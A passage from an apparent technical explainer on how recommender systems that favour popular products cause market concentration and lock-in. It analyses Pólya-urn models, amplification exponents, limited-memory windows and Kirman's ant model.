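Lock-in on the less popular product is much less likely when a shop adds a recommender to an established market. After 100 unaided purchases with b = 0.7, A is usually about 40 sales ahead, and the probability that B is level or ahead is well under one in 10,000. The recommender would then almost always recommend A, raising its share from 70% to 85%. The risk is therefore mainly for new products that start out together, or for shops whose recommender has been running since the first sale.

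When the system counts every past purchase, the lead becomes safer over time. In the same example, while A leads, its margin grows by about 70 sales per 100 purchases, so the chance of A losing the lead soon becomes negligible. If the system counted only the last ten purchases, the margin could never exceed ten, and a run of sales for the other product could put that product ahead at any time.

### More products and longer lists

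Fleder and Hosanagar limited the model to two products to keep the mathematics manageable. Their argument extends to larger catalogues, where lock-in is easier. A product that gets all the recommendations can keep the lead if it outsells the buyers' favourite, which it can do even with an unaided share up to α/(1 − α) below the favourite's. In a catalogue of 100 products whose favourite has an unaided share of 10%, an α of just over 9% is enough for any product to keep the lead, including one that almost nobody would choose unaided. With two products, such an unpopular product would need an α close to 50% to keep the lead.

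In a large catalogue, the best seller doesn't necessarily have a majority of sales either. If 100 products appeal equally to buyers and α is 0.2, the best seller ends up with 20.8% of sales and each of the others with 0.8%. One product far outsells the rest, but four fifths of purchases still follow buyers' tastes.

Most shops show a list instead of a single item. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) analyses a system that ranks the most-selected items by number of selections and shows them to users who are more likely to pick items near the top. The order eventually stops changing. In a symmetric market, every order is equally likely to be the final one, so chance decides second and third place as well as first.

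Recommending a short list of popular products can concentrate a market more than recommending only the best seller. When Fleder and Hosanagar simulated a market with 50 products, showing only the best seller raised the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81, while showing the top five raised it to 0.85. They attribute the difference to a better chance that at least one of the five suits the buyer. A list might still protect buyers by letting them compare products. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) models this as a competition in which popular items are more likely to appear among the options, while quality affects which of them the user chooses. Several stable outcomes can still exist in this model, because a good item that rarely appears on the list has few chances to be chosen.

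Another simplification in the two-urn model is that buyers accept a recommendation for either product with the same probability. In practice, people probably accept recommendations more readily for things they like. Whether B can keep a lead depends only on the share of buyers who accept a recommendation for B. With b = 0.7, that share must be at least 29%, even if nearly everyone accepts a recommendation for A.

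### Several groups of buyers

The model follows one group of similar buyers whose members don't change. Fleder and Hosanagar defend this by noting that many firms regroup customers only periodically, because regrouping them after every purchase takes too much computing power. They drop this assumption when they simulate collaborative filters.

The buyers in a group don't have to be identical. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study response curves with a jump at 50% and point out that such a curve can be an average over people who react differently. If buyers arrive in random order, the average curve is enough to determine how the shares develop.

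Whether different groups share a record matters much more. Suppose a shop has many groups of equal size, each with its own record, and b = 0.7 and α = 0.5 in all of them. A ends up with 85% of sales in about 73% of the groups and with 35% in the rest. Its share of the whole market is 71%, almost the same as its unaided share of 70%. The shop's sales totals would therefore show almost no effect, even though the recommender has raised A's share by 15 points in some groups and lowered it by 35 points in others. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore limit their conclusion to concentration "among a set of similar users". If all groups shared one record, the same product would lead in every group and A's total share would be either 85% or 35%.

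### Why a random past purchase gives a different result

If the system shows only the best seller, a small lead can grow. When two products appeal equally to buyers, α is 0.5, and one product has 51% of recorded sales, that product gets every recommendation and has a 75% chance of the next sale. In the model of Bressan and colleagues, the system instead recommends a random past purchase, so the same product gets 51% of recommendations and has a 50.5% chance of the next sale. That chance is less than its share of sales, so its lead shrinks.

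In the ten-purchase example from the first section, A led by eight sales to four. If half of all later buyers follow recommendations drawn in proportion to sales, A's share returns to 50% in the long run. If the shop instead recommends only the best seller to those buyers, B's chance of ever catching up is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%. If it never does, A's share settles at 75%.

The two rules also differ in how fast the share approaches its long-run value. The best-seller curve is flat on either side of 50%, so purchases behave like independent draws once the leader is settled. The expected gap to the long-run share then shrinks to a tenth when the purchase record grows tenfold, whatever the value of α. With proportional recommendations and α = 0.9, the same reduction requires a record 10 billion times as large.

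Rules between the proportional rule and the best-seller rule show where lock-in begins. Franchini describes a model in which some voters look at a fixed number of earlier votes and follow the majority. A shop could apply this by drawing a few past purchases at random and recommending the product that appears most often. A sample of one gives the proportional rule, and larger samples come closer to the best-seller rule. With a sample of three, the chance that the system recommends a product with recorded share x is 3x² − 2x³, which rises faster than x when x is near 50%. In Pemantle's example of this curve, the share always goes to 0 or 100% if everyone follows the recommendation.

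When some buyers choose for themselves and the products appeal equally, an even split is unstable if α times the slope of this curve at x = 0.5 is greater than 1. The next table lists the threshold value of α for different sample sizes.

| Past purchases in the sample | Following probability above which a lead can last |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 3 | 67% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 101 | 12% |
| The whole record | 0% |

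All these systems use the same sales data. A larger sample just makes the system more likely to recommend the product that is actually ahead, and this allows a small lead to sustain itself.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that lock-in can occur even if popularity also affects buyers gradually, so that the curve slopes on either side of the jump. The less-liked product has a positive probability of keeping the lead forever if the jump is larger than the difference in appeal. That difference is how much more often people choose the better-liked product when both are equally popular. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model the jump equals α, so this condition gives exactly the threshold derived earlier. Gelastopoulos and colleagues mention algorithms that emphasise popularity ranks as one possible cause of such a jump.

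Rules with an amplification exponent β above 1 approach the best-seller rule as β increases. When β is 10, a product with 60% of recorded sales already gets 98% of recommendations.

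## When does the leader's share level off, and when does it keep growing?

Most ways of favouring popular products lie between the proportional rule and the best-seller rule. For these, a product's long-run share depends on where its response curve crosses the diagonal, the line on which the chance of the next sale equals the recorded share. A crossing is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it. If there is only one stable crossing, the share settles there regardless of early sales. If there are several, early sales determine which one it reaches. The leader's share can approach 100% only if the curve meets the diagonal at 100%, that is, if a product with all recorded sales would also get every new one.

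### Why sales settle at stable shares

In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) proved the original version of the convergence theorem used earlier, that a product's share settles at a value where f(x) = x. They also showed that if the curve stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of converging to a crossing where the slope is below 1 and zero probability of converging to one where the slope is above 1.

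The earlier comparison of systematic push and random noise is an example of stochastic approximation, which, as Pemantle explains, researchers first used to find the zero of a function from noisy measurements. When the record holds n purchases, the next one changes the product's share by

(f(x) − x + noise) / (n + 1),

where the noise is zero on average. Without the noise, the share would follow a smooth path. Each doubling of the record would take it about equally far along this path, and it would come to rest only at a crossing. The real share wobbles around such a path, and the wobbles shrink as the record grows.

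Noise also explains why the share never settles at an unstable crossing. Suppose the share is very close to such a crossing after n purchases. Chance alone can then move it about 1/√n away. The combined effect of all later noise is about the same size, so there is a fair probability that it won't bring the share back before the systematic push carries it further away. This probability doesn't shrink as n grows. To stay near the crossing forever, the share would have to escape this risk again and again, which has probability zero.

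The curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it, so the share drifts towards the point of contact on one side and away from it on the other. Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, showed that the share can settle at such a point if the drift towards it is weak enough, because a slow approach leaves the share too far away for the fading noise to carry it across. This matters only at the exact boundary between two regimes, where a small change in the curve would make a pair of crossings appear or vanish.

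### Lock-in in economics

A response curve with several stable shares is the mathematical form of an argument that the economist Brian Arthur made famous. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) lists four features of markets in which past choices make an option more attractive. The outcome may be inefficient even if every buyer chooses rationally, it is hard to predict, market shares become hard to change, and early accidents don't average out over time. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that buyers who try to anticipate which technology others will adopt can make the lock-in worse.

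Arthur had in mind technologies that improve as more people adopt them, like the electric cars in the earlier example. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* mentions railway gauges. A gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. Recommendations can produce the same curve without making the product more useful.

### Four regimes when every buyer follows

The classification is simplest if every buyer follows the recommendation (α = 1). Gottfried and Grosskinsky give each product a weight F(k) that depends on its number of sales, k. The chance that a product gets the next sale is its weight divided by the total weight of all products. With the amplification exponent β, F(k) = k^β, but their results cover many other rules. If all products have the same weight function, there are four possible outcomes.

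| How the weight grows | Example | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of 1/F(k) over all k is finite | k² | Strong monopoly: one product makes all but finitely many sales |
| The sum is infinite, but F(k)/k grows without limit | k × log k | Weak monopoly: one product's share approaches 100%, but the others keep selling |
| F(k)/k approaches a positive constant | k | Random shares, as in the Pólya urn |
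| F(k)/k approaches zero | √k | Equal shares |

For powers k^β, any β above 1 produces a strong monopoly with probability 1, and any β below 1 leads to equal shares.

The criterion with the sum comes from imagining that each product has its own clock, independent of the others. When a product has k sales, its clock adds the next one after a random time that averages 1/F(k). If these times follow an exponential distribution, the order in which the clocks add sales has the same probabilities as in the original process. With F(k) = k², the average times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so each clock adds infinitely many sales in a finite time. The first product to reach infinitely many sales becomes the monopolist, because the others have only a finite number by then.

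With F(k) = k, the average waits add up to 7.5 after 1,000 sales and 14.4 after a million, and the total grows without limit. No product reaches infinitely many sales in a finite time, so every product keeps selling.

Suppose β = 2 and each of two products has one recorded sale. Multiplying the chances of each sale in an unbroken run shows that in 54% of markets, the product that gets the next sale also gets every later one. In the remaining markets, the loser's total varies greatly, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky note that its distribution has a heavy tail.

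Weak monopolies develop far more slowly. For the weight k × log k, Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that the logarithm of one product's sales eventually becomes a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the other's, the value of which depends on chance. If the multiple for the losing product is 0.8, it has about 63,000 sales (6% of the total) when the leader has a million, and 16 million (1.6%) when the leader has a billion. With more than two products, the runner-up ends up with almost all the sales that don't go to the leader.

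Weights that grow exponentially with past sales favor the leader even more strongly than powers do. In one of Gottfried and Grosskinsky's examples, three products start with 6, 4 and 4 sales, and a product with k sales has weight e^k. The leader has a 65% to 71% chance of making every further sale. If the starting record is large, it alone determines the winner under such a rule, even if each product's weight is multiplied by a constant to reflect its quality.

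For some weights, though not for simple powers, the shares never settle. Gottfried and Grosskinsky construct an example with two products in which one product's share swings between 50% and 75% forever, each swing taking longer than the last.

### What an early lead is worth

For β above 1, it is certain that some product will take the market, but not which one. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote a theorem for two equally attractive products with large starting records. If the leader has N + d sales and the other product has N − d, the leader's chance of becoming the monopolist is approximately

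Φ(d × √(4β − 2) / √N),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With β = 2 and a start at 610 against 590 sales, N is 600 and d is 10. The expression in brackets is then exactly 1, and the leader has an 84% chance of taking the market.

We can derive this number from the clocks. With β = 2, a product with k sales takes about 1/k on average to make all its remaining sales. The leader is therefore ahead by an average of 1/590 − 1/610, or about 0.000056. The difference between the two clocks also has a standard deviation of 0.000056, so the leader loses only if chance sets it back by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of 16%.

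As in the Pólya urn, the same percentage lead is more likely to last if it is based on more sales. In each row of this table, the leader has 50.8% of sales and β is 2.

| Starting record | Leader's chance of taking the market |
|---|---|
| 61 to 59 | 62% |
| 610 to 590 | 84% |
| 6,100 to 5,900 | 99.9% |

Stronger amplification also raises the leader's chance of winning. With a lead of 610 to 590, that chance is 74% for β = 1.1, 79% for β = 1.5 and 96% for β = 5.

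The winner may still need a long time to take over. If both clocks ran at their average speed, starting from 610 and 590 sales, the loser would stop at about 18,000 sales. The leader would reach a 90% share only after the shop had made about 160,000 sales in total, more than a hundred times the 1,200 it started with. A shop could see only a modest lead for years while a product was on its way to a strong monopoly.

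Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, study when two products tie for the last time. If the products are equally attractive and β is at most one half, the lead keeps switching between them forever. For any higher β, one product eventually takes a permanent lead, although the shares still approach an even split if β is below 1. With β = 0.75, for instance, the leader's margin shrinks to zero in percentage points but keeps growing in units sold.

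### When one product is better

Real products differ in quality and in how prominently the shop displays them. Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, add both to the model. Each product has a fixed visibility, which depends on its position in a list, and a quality, which is the probability that a buyer who tries it goes on to buy it. A purchase comes about in two steps:

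1. A visitor tries one product, chosen with a probability proportional to visibility × (recorded share)^β.
2. The visitor buys it with a probability equal to its quality. If not, the shares stay the same and the next visitor arrives.

The chance that a product makes the next sale is therefore proportional to visibility × quality × x^β. At a stable share this chance must equal x itself, so x^(1−β) has to be proportional to visibility × quality. For β below 1, it follows that the long-run shares are proportional to

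(visibility × quality)^(1/(1−β)).

Maldonado and colleagues prove that the market converges to these shares with probability 1, regardless of how it starts. The exponent 1/(1 − β) magnifies quality differences. The next table shows the effect for two products when one's visibility × quality is 10% higher.

| β | Long-run share of the better product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 59% |
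| 0.9 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 100% |

A recommender with an exponent just below 1 can therefore give a slightly better product nearly the whole market without any lock-in. That product would win again if the market started over, so the concentration is predictable. Visibility matters as much as quality, though, and a mediocre product in the top position can beat a better one further down.

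Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2023), in *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets*, interpret the formula as a compromise between concentration and diversity. They prove that the long-run shares maximise the sum of two terms. One is the average logarithm of visibility × quality, weighted by market share, which is highest if the product with the highest visibility × quality makes all the sales. The other is 1 − β times the Shannon entropy of the shares, a measure of diversity that is highest if all products sell equally. As β approaches 1, the weight on diversity falls to zero. They also show that, with several types of buyers who have different tastes, a balance with positive shares for all products still exists if every type has an exponent below 1.

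At β = 1, the better product's share approaches 100%, but very slowly. In terms of the clocks, its sales grow exponentially at a rate 10% higher than its rival's. Ignoring chance in the early sales, the rival's sales are then roughly the better product's sales raised to the power 1/1.1. When the better product has a million sales, the rival has about 285,000, or 22% of the market. Most sales records would therefore look like those of a healthy two-product market.

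Above β = 1, early sales matter again. The crossing at which both products sell still exists, but it is now unstable and separates the starting shares from which each product tends to win. For β = 2 and a 10% edge, this boundary is at a 47.6% share for the better product. If the starting record is large, the better product takes the market from any higher share and loses it from any lower one. If the record is small, either product can win from either side. With β = 1.1 and the same edge, the boundary is at 28%, so the better product can recover from a much worse start.

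Jiang and colleagues found that a quality difference can prolong such a contest. For β = 2, the chance that the last tie comes after t purchases falls roughly as t^(−1.5) for equal products but more slowly, as 1/t, for unequal ones. This is probably because the better product sometimes starts badly and takes a long time to catch up.

With more than two products and β above 1, several products keep a share of the market at some of the crossings, as in a split of 60%, 40% and 0%. Maldonado and colleagues' method can prove these splits unstable only under certain conditions, so it left open whether a market could end up at one. The sum criterion applies to the same purchase rule and implies a strong monopoly with probability 1, so the probability of ending up at such a split is 0.

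Maldonado and colleagues also simulated 40 markets, each with 50 songs and a million visitors, modelled on an earlier music-download experiment. They ordered the songs by quality. With β at 0.5, 0.75 or 1, downloads of each song barely differed between markets. With β at 1.25, the most downloaded song varied from market to market, and the outcome was least predictable when the songs with the most initial appeal were the lowest in quality. The theory assumes infinitely many sales, but in a smaller example with five songs and β up to 0.5, the shares had roughly settled after 10,000 visitors.

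These results require a fixed list. When the researchers sorted songs by number of downloads, outcomes became less predictable at β = 1 and, to a smaller extent, at β = 0.5. Sorting by popularity puts successful songs in more visible positions, which increases their lead beyond the effect of β. Because the exponent β describes only how buyers react to download counts, it can understate the total feedback in a shop that also sorts by sales.

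### A ceiling on the leader's share

All these monopolies depend on the assumption that every purchase responds to past sales. Suppose that a fraction 1 − α of purchases follow the buyer's own taste again, and let g(x) be the chance that the system recommends the product when its recorded share is x. The response curve is then

f(x) = (1 − α)b + αg(x).

Since g(x) cannot exceed 1, the product's long-run share cannot exceed (1 − α)b + α. If 30% of buyers would choose the product unaided and half of purchases follow recommendations, the ceiling is 65%. This ceiling applies to every display rule, and the best-seller rule reaches it. A product's share also cannot stay below (1 − α)b, so a rival that some buyers would choose unaided never disappears.

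Even a few independent buyers rule out both kinds of monopoly, but the leader's share can still come close to 100%. With b = 0.5 and α = 0.99, its ceiling is 99.5%.

### When equally liked products lock in

How close the leader gets to this ceiling depends on both α and β. The condition derived here is not a published theorem but an application of Hill and colleagues' rule to two products that appeal equally to buyers. If the system recommends in proportion to sales raised to the power β, then

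g(x) = x^β / (x^β + (1 − x)^β).

Suppose that one product has a small lead, with a recorded share of 0.5 + d. The ratio of its sales to its rival's is about 1 + 4d. Raising this to the power β gives about 1 + 4βd, so the product gets a fraction 0.5 + βd of recommendations. The slope of g at an even split is therefore β. As with recommendations based on a sample of past purchases, a lead can last if α times this slope is greater than 1, which means that

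αβ > 1.

For example, with β = 2 and α = 0.8, a product with 51% of recorded sales gets 52% of recommendations and has a 51.6% chance of the next sale. With α = 0.4, the chance would be 50.8%, and the lead would shrink.

If αβ is at most 1, an even split is the only stable share. If αβ is greater than 1, there are two stable shares, one with each product in the lead. For this to happen, α, the probability of following the recommendation, must exceed 1/β, which is 80% for β = 1.25, 50% for β = 2 and 10% for β = 10. At β = 1, no α below 100% is enough.

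For β = 2, the leader's stable share has a simple formula. Write the share as 0.5 + d again, this time without assuming that d is small. Then g(x) is exactly 0.5 + 2d/(1 + 4d²), and the share reproduces itself if

d = 2αd / (1 + 4d²).

Apart from an even split (d = 0), this requires 1 + 4d² = 2α. The leader's long-run share is therefore

½ + ½√(2α − 1).

| Following probability α | Leader's long-run share (β = 2) | Ceiling |
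|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 72.4% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 88.7% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 95% |

The leader's share rises steeply just above the threshold. Raising α from 50% to 55% moves the market from an even split to one where the leader has almost two thirds, although only one purchase in 20 has changed from taste to following. A shop that makes its recommendations slightly more prominent could therefore see a large change in concentration, at least in the long run.

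The formula also illustrates Arthur's point about inflexible market shares. With α = 0.8, the leader has about 887 of a shop's first 1,000 sales, so its rival would need 774 sales in a row to draw level. After 100,000 sales, the rival would need more than 77,000 in a row. If the system still counts every sale, a promotion that might have reversed the outcome in the first week is far too small to do so a few years later.

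Just below the threshold, a lead fades very slowly. With β = 2 and α = 0.45, αβ is 0.9, and a small lead shrinks at the same rate as under the proportional rule with α = 0.9. The record must grow about a thousandfold before the lead halves.

### Unequal tastes and larger catalogues

When buyers prefer one product, the same curve can have one stable share or two. Suppose b is 0.6 for product A and β is 2. With α = 0.5, the only stable share is 75%. At that share, A gets 0.75²/(0.75² + 0.25²), or 90%, of recommendations, and its share stays at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. A ends up 15 points above its unaided share in every market, even if B leads early.

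With α = 0.8, A ends up with 91% of sales if it keeps the lead, and B ends up with 86% if B does. The boundary between these outcomes is a 47% share for A. Solving the equation for other values of α shows that B can hold a lasting lead only if α is above about 67%. The threshold was 50% for two equally liked products, so a moderate difference in taste provides some protection against lock-in. The best-seller rule provides much less protection. With b = 0.6, B could keep a lead under that rule once α exceeded 17%.

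An exponent below 1 has the opposite effect. With b = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, A's share settles at 57%, slightly below its unaided share, because the leader's share of recommendations is smaller than its share of sales. The better product gained from an exponent below 1 in the trial-offer model because quality affected every purchase, including those that responded to popularity, but in this model buyers who follow the recommendation take whatever the system shows them.

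As with the best-seller rule, having more products makes lock-in easier. Suppose ten products appeal equally to buyers, with β = 2 and α = 0.45. An even split withstands small changes because αβ is 0.9, which is below 1. But a product whose share rises from 10% to about 13% tends to keep growing and can settle at 43%, while each of the others falls to about 6%. With only two products, the same values of α and β always lead back to an even split. An even split therefore breaks down in a catalogue of any size when αβ is above 1, but in a large catalogue it can also break down when αβ is below 1.

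### Squared shares on social networks

Bressan and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind on the six social networks described earlier. The user a buyer consults now recommends a product with probability proportional to the square of its share of that user's purchases (β = 2). Buyers again followed the recommendation with probability 0.2.

The researchers simulated markets with two and with ten products, in which buyers liked one product, on average, between one and five times as much as any other. They ran each simulation ten times, until the shares had almost stopped changing, and the runs gave very similar results. The recommender raised the favourite's share, but always by less on the real networks than in a fully connected market, where everyone is equally likely to consult anyone else. The increase could be large when many products competed.

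A calculation for a single shared record, assuming all buyers have the average taste, suggests why the number of products matters. If buyers like the favourite five times as much as each alternative, its share without the recommender is 83% with one rival and 36% with nine. The recommender raises these shares to 86% and 46%. With nine rivals, the favourite has more market share left to gain, and squaring puts it much further ahead of each small competitor.

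Bressan and colleagues conclude that social networks don't promote this growth and often dampen it. But their simulations provide little evidence about lock-in. With α = 0.2 and β = 2, αβ is only 0.4, and a market with one shared record could not lock in at these values, whether it had two or ten equally liked products. Given the response curve, the absence of large, unpredictable swings is therefore expected even without a network. A test with α at 0.6 or 0.8 would show whether social ties can also prevent lock-in where a shared record would produce it.

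### Conditions and outcomes

The table covers two products and a system that counts every past purchase with an exponent β. When α is below 1, the unaided share b is strictly between 0 and 1, and quality affects only the purchases that follow taste.

| Leader's long-run share | Conditions | Do early sales affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at the unaided share | α below 1 and β = 1 | No |
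| Levels off at the unaided share (50%) | α below 1, equally liked products, αβ at most 1 | No |
| Levels off below the unaided share | α below 1, β below 1, one product preferred | No |
| Levels off higher, at or below (1 − α)b + α | α below 1, equally liked products, αβ above 1 | Yes, they decide which product leads |
| Levels off higher, at or below (1 − α)b + α | α below 1, β above 1, one product preferred | Only if α is high enough for the other product to keep a lead |
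| Levels off at a share set by visibility and quality | α = 1 and β below 1 | No |
| Levels off at a random share | α = 1, β = 1, equally attractive products | Yes |
| Approaches 100% (weak monopoly) | α = 1, β = 1, one product more attractive | No, the more attractive product wins |
| Approaches 100% (strong monopoly) | α = 1 and β above 1 | Yes, they decide which product wins |

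## What changes when only recent purchases count?

Almost all the outcomes so far assume that the system counts every sale since the start. Each new sale changes the recorded shares less as the total grows, which is why shares settle. If the system counts only the last m purchases, each new sale always has a weight of 1/m, so the recorded share keeps moving. With m = 100, one sale can shift it by a percentage point, whether the shop has made a thousand sales or a billion. The share can settle only if the last m purchases are all of one product and no buyer ever chooses anything else. Gradually reducing the weight of old purchases has much the same effect, as long as the newest sale always gets the same weight.

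### Why systems discard old purchases

*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes how the e-commerce company prepares the buyer histories it uses to train a model to predict a buyer's next step. Old clicks dominate the raw histories and no longer reflect what the buyer wants. Shopify therefore drops clicks older than 30 days, and carts, favourites and checkouts older than 90 days, but it keeps purchases of any age. Shopify also noticed that a model trained only on these histories learns to repeat them, so it added training data that lists only a buyer's first purchases of a product, from a merchant or in a category.

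Popularity can go out of date even faster. *Rolling Forward* (2025) tests recommenders for credit bonds, including one that simply ranks bonds by popularity. When this ranking used only the previous five days instead of the full history, its mean average precision rose from 0.32 to 0.78. (This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if the relevant items are near the top.)

Bonds are an extreme case, and the best memory length varies considerably between datasets. *Self-Evolving Memory for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tests a model that uses a person's latest interactions to select which part of its memory to use. Using the latest two worked at least as well as using four, six or eight. *R3-REC* (2026) got its best results with histories of 50 interactions on one dataset and 150 on another. Histories of 200 or more brought back stale or conflicting evidence. According to *Is Sliding Window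 All You Need?* (2026), older events are more likely to help if tastes change slowly.

All these tests measure how well a system predicts what users do next, not how a shorter memory affects how sales are divided between products. Short memories are common in popularity lists too. Bressan and colleagues name Amazon, Yelp, TripAdvisor, SoundCloud and Last.fm as sites that suggested trending items in 2016.

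### When every buyer follows

Suppose the system picks one of the last m purchases at random and recommends that product, and every buyer takes the recommendation (α = 1). One product always ends up with all the sales. If the system picked from the complete record instead, this would be a Pólya urn, in which both products keep selling.

In *A Binary Communication Channel With Memory Based on a Finite Queue*, Zhong, Alajaji and Takahara (2007) study the same process as a model of errors on a communication line. Their queue holds a fixed number of balls, each red or black. Each step picks a ball from the queue, adds one of the same colour at the front and pushes out the last one. If every step copies a colour from the queue, the queue eventually contains only one colour and can no longer change.

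To see why, consider a window of ten purchases. The next buyer has at least a 1/10 chance of picking the product that sold last. If that buyer does, the following buyer has at least a 2/10 chance of picking it too, and so on. The chance that the next ten buyers all pick it is at least 1/10 × 2/10 × … × 10/10, or about one in 2,800. This minimum applies after every purchase, so such a run must happen sooner or later, unless another product fills the window first.

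The winner depends on the order of the sales in the window as well as on their number. The formula for this, derived here, follows from counting how often buyers can still copy each sale. Number the positions from 1 for the oldest sale to m for the newest. A sale at position j stays in the window for j more recommendations, and each of them picks it with chance 1/m. It can therefore expect j/m direct copies, and every copy enters the window as the newest sale. This suggests giving each sale a value proportional to j. The values add up to 1 if the sale at position j is worth

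2j / (m(m + 1)).

A product's total value then stays the same on average. If the product has k sales in the window, the next purchase moves each one place closer to leaving, which lowers the product's total value by 2k/(m(m + 1)). The product also has a k/m chance of making that next sale, which would add 2/(m + 1), so its expected gain equals its loss. Once one product fills the window, its value is 1 and every other product's is 0. A product's chance of winning therefore equals its total value at the start.

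With m = 10, a product that holds the four newest places has a (7 + 8 + 9 + 10) × 2/110 = 62% chance of taking over. If it holds the four oldest places, its chance is 18%, although its recorded share is 40% in both cases. A promotion just before the shop turns on such a recommender therefore increases that chance more than one that brought in the same number of sales a little earlier.

The takeover can be slow. Treating the product's total value as a random walk suggests that a takeover from an even start requires about 0.35 × m² purchases on average, where m is the number of recent purchases that count. That is about 3,500 purchases for a memory of 100 and 350,000 for a memory of 1,000. A memory of a million would require hundreds of billions of purchases, so in practice the products' shares would look like those of a Pólya urn.

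### When some buyers choose for themselves

When α is below 1, no product can remain the only one in the window, because buyers with other tastes always bring rivals back. An urn model with finite memory describes this case exactly. Later papers trace this model to *A Communication Channel Modeled on Contagion*, in which Alajaji and Fuja used Pólya's urn to describe errors that arrive in clusters, like defects in memory chips.

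*Pólya Threshold Graphs* (Yu, Alajaji and Gharesifard, 2026) restates the rule using an urn. Each draw adds balls of the colour drawn, and those balls leave the urn m draws later. The initial balls stay permanently and represent taste. Suppose the urn starts with five red and five black balls, and each draw adds two balls that stay for ten draws. After the tenth draw, the urn always contains ten permanent and 20 temporary balls. Two thirds of draws then copy a recent one, so α is 2/3. For the first m draws, the urn behaves exactly like an ordinary Pólya urn, because no balls have left yet.

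In the long run, the recorded share has the same distribution as in an ordinary Pólya urn after m draws, starting with the same permanent balls. To see why, suppose the m sales in the window have the same joint distribution as the first m draws from that urn. The next sale then has the same odds as draw m + 1. Since the order of draws doesn't affect their probability, draws 2 to m + 1 have the same joint distribution as draws 1 to m. The distribution therefore stays the same when the next sale replaces the oldest one in the window.

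The number of sales in the window thus follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is what results from drawing a probability from a Beta distribution and then making m independent choices with it. In the terms used here, the two parameters of the Beta distribution are

m(1 − α)b/α and m(1 − α)(1 − b)/α.

Its average is b, the unaided share, and the standard deviation of the recorded share simplifies to

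√( b(1 − b) / (α + m(1 − α)) ).

If two products appeal equally to buyers, both parameters equal m(1 − α)/(2α). An even split is the most likely state when they are above 1, while the most likely states when they are below 1 are those in which one product accounts for every purchase in the window. At α = 0.9, the parameters equal 1 when m = 18, and all 19 possible splits are then equally likely. The corresponding window is 2 purchases at α = 0.5 and 198 at α = 0.99.

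With a window of ten purchases and α = 0.9, a single product fills the whole window 32% of the time and holds at least eight of the ten places 66% of the time. In ten coin flips, one side comes up at least eight times only 11% of the time. This shop's recent sales would usually show a dominant product, but it would not always be the same one.

### Ants and changing leaders

Biologists had puzzled over similar behaviour in ants. A colony with two identical food sources tends to concentrate on one for a while and then switch to the other. In 1993 the economist Alan Kirman proposed a model to explain this, in which an ant changes source either by itself or because another ant recruits it. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020) set out the model and solve it in full in *Schrödinger's ants*.

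If each purchase replaces a random sale in the window instead of the oldest one, the sales correspond to the ants. A purchase that copies another sale corresponds to an ant being recruited, and a purchase based on taste corresponds to an ant choosing on its own. Multiplying out the chances of gaining and losing a sale shows that this variant has the same beta-binomial distribution as the window that drops its oldest sale.

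In Kirman's model, the outcome depends on a single ratio that compares independent changes with recruitment. If the ratio is above 1, the colony usually splits fairly evenly, and if it is below 1, most ants visit the same source at any one time. For the window, the ratio equals m(1 − α)/(2α), so the boundary is again at 18 purchases when α is 0.9. Moran and colleagues stress that neither source is an equilibrium when the ratio is below 1, because the colony always leaves eventually, even without an outside shock.

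The time between switches depends on how often ants change source independently, not on the strength of recruitment, because stronger recruitment makes a takeover faster but no more likely. The takeover formula gives an estimate of this time for the shop. Suppose product A has filled a window of ten and α is 0.9. The next buyer has a 5% chance of choosing B by taste, and that single sale has a 2/11, or 18%, chance of taking over the window if everyone else follows. The lead therefore changes about once every 110 purchases. With random replacement, a single entry has only a 10% chance of taking over, so the lead changes about once every 200 purchases.

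*From Ants to Fishing Vessels* (2020) notes that geneticists and political scientists use equivalent models, with mutation or a voter's personal bias in place of ants acting independently. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) adds a food source that the colony depletes as it feeds. The longer the ants stay, the more likely they are to leave, and after switching they are unlikely to switch again soon. A product that buyers gradually tire of might lose its lead in a similar way.

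### The cumulative share still settles

The recorded share fluctuates forever, but the cumulative share approaches b in every market. The odds of the next purchase depend only on the last m purchases, so the window is a Markov chain with finitely many states. By a standard theorem, the fraction of time such a chain spends in each state converges with probability 1, as long as there is some state that the chain can always reach again.

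Bressan and colleagues observed both effects in a simulation in which each user's recommendations came from that user's last 100 purchases and α was 0.2. The largest gap between any user's recorded share and its expected limit fell quickly at first and then kept oscillating around 22 percentage points. The same gap for cumulative shares went to zero.

The 22-point gap under this weak recommender is for the most extreme user in a whole network, and most of it would probably occur without any recommendations. If someone makes 100 independent choices between two equally attractive options, the share going to either option has a standard deviation of five points. Among roughly 100,000 such people, the one furthest from the average would typically be more than four standard deviations away, or about 22 points.

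For a fixed memory length, the Markov chain argument also settles the question about single markets that Bressan and colleagues left open. The users' windows together still have finitely many possible states, and from any state there is some chance that every user will refill their window with purchases based on taste.

Forgetting old purchases also makes the cumulative share much more predictable. The next table gives standard deviations for two equally liked products at α = 0.9. The figures for windows come from formulas derived here. Those for the complete record were given earlier, for an urn that starts with one sale of each product.

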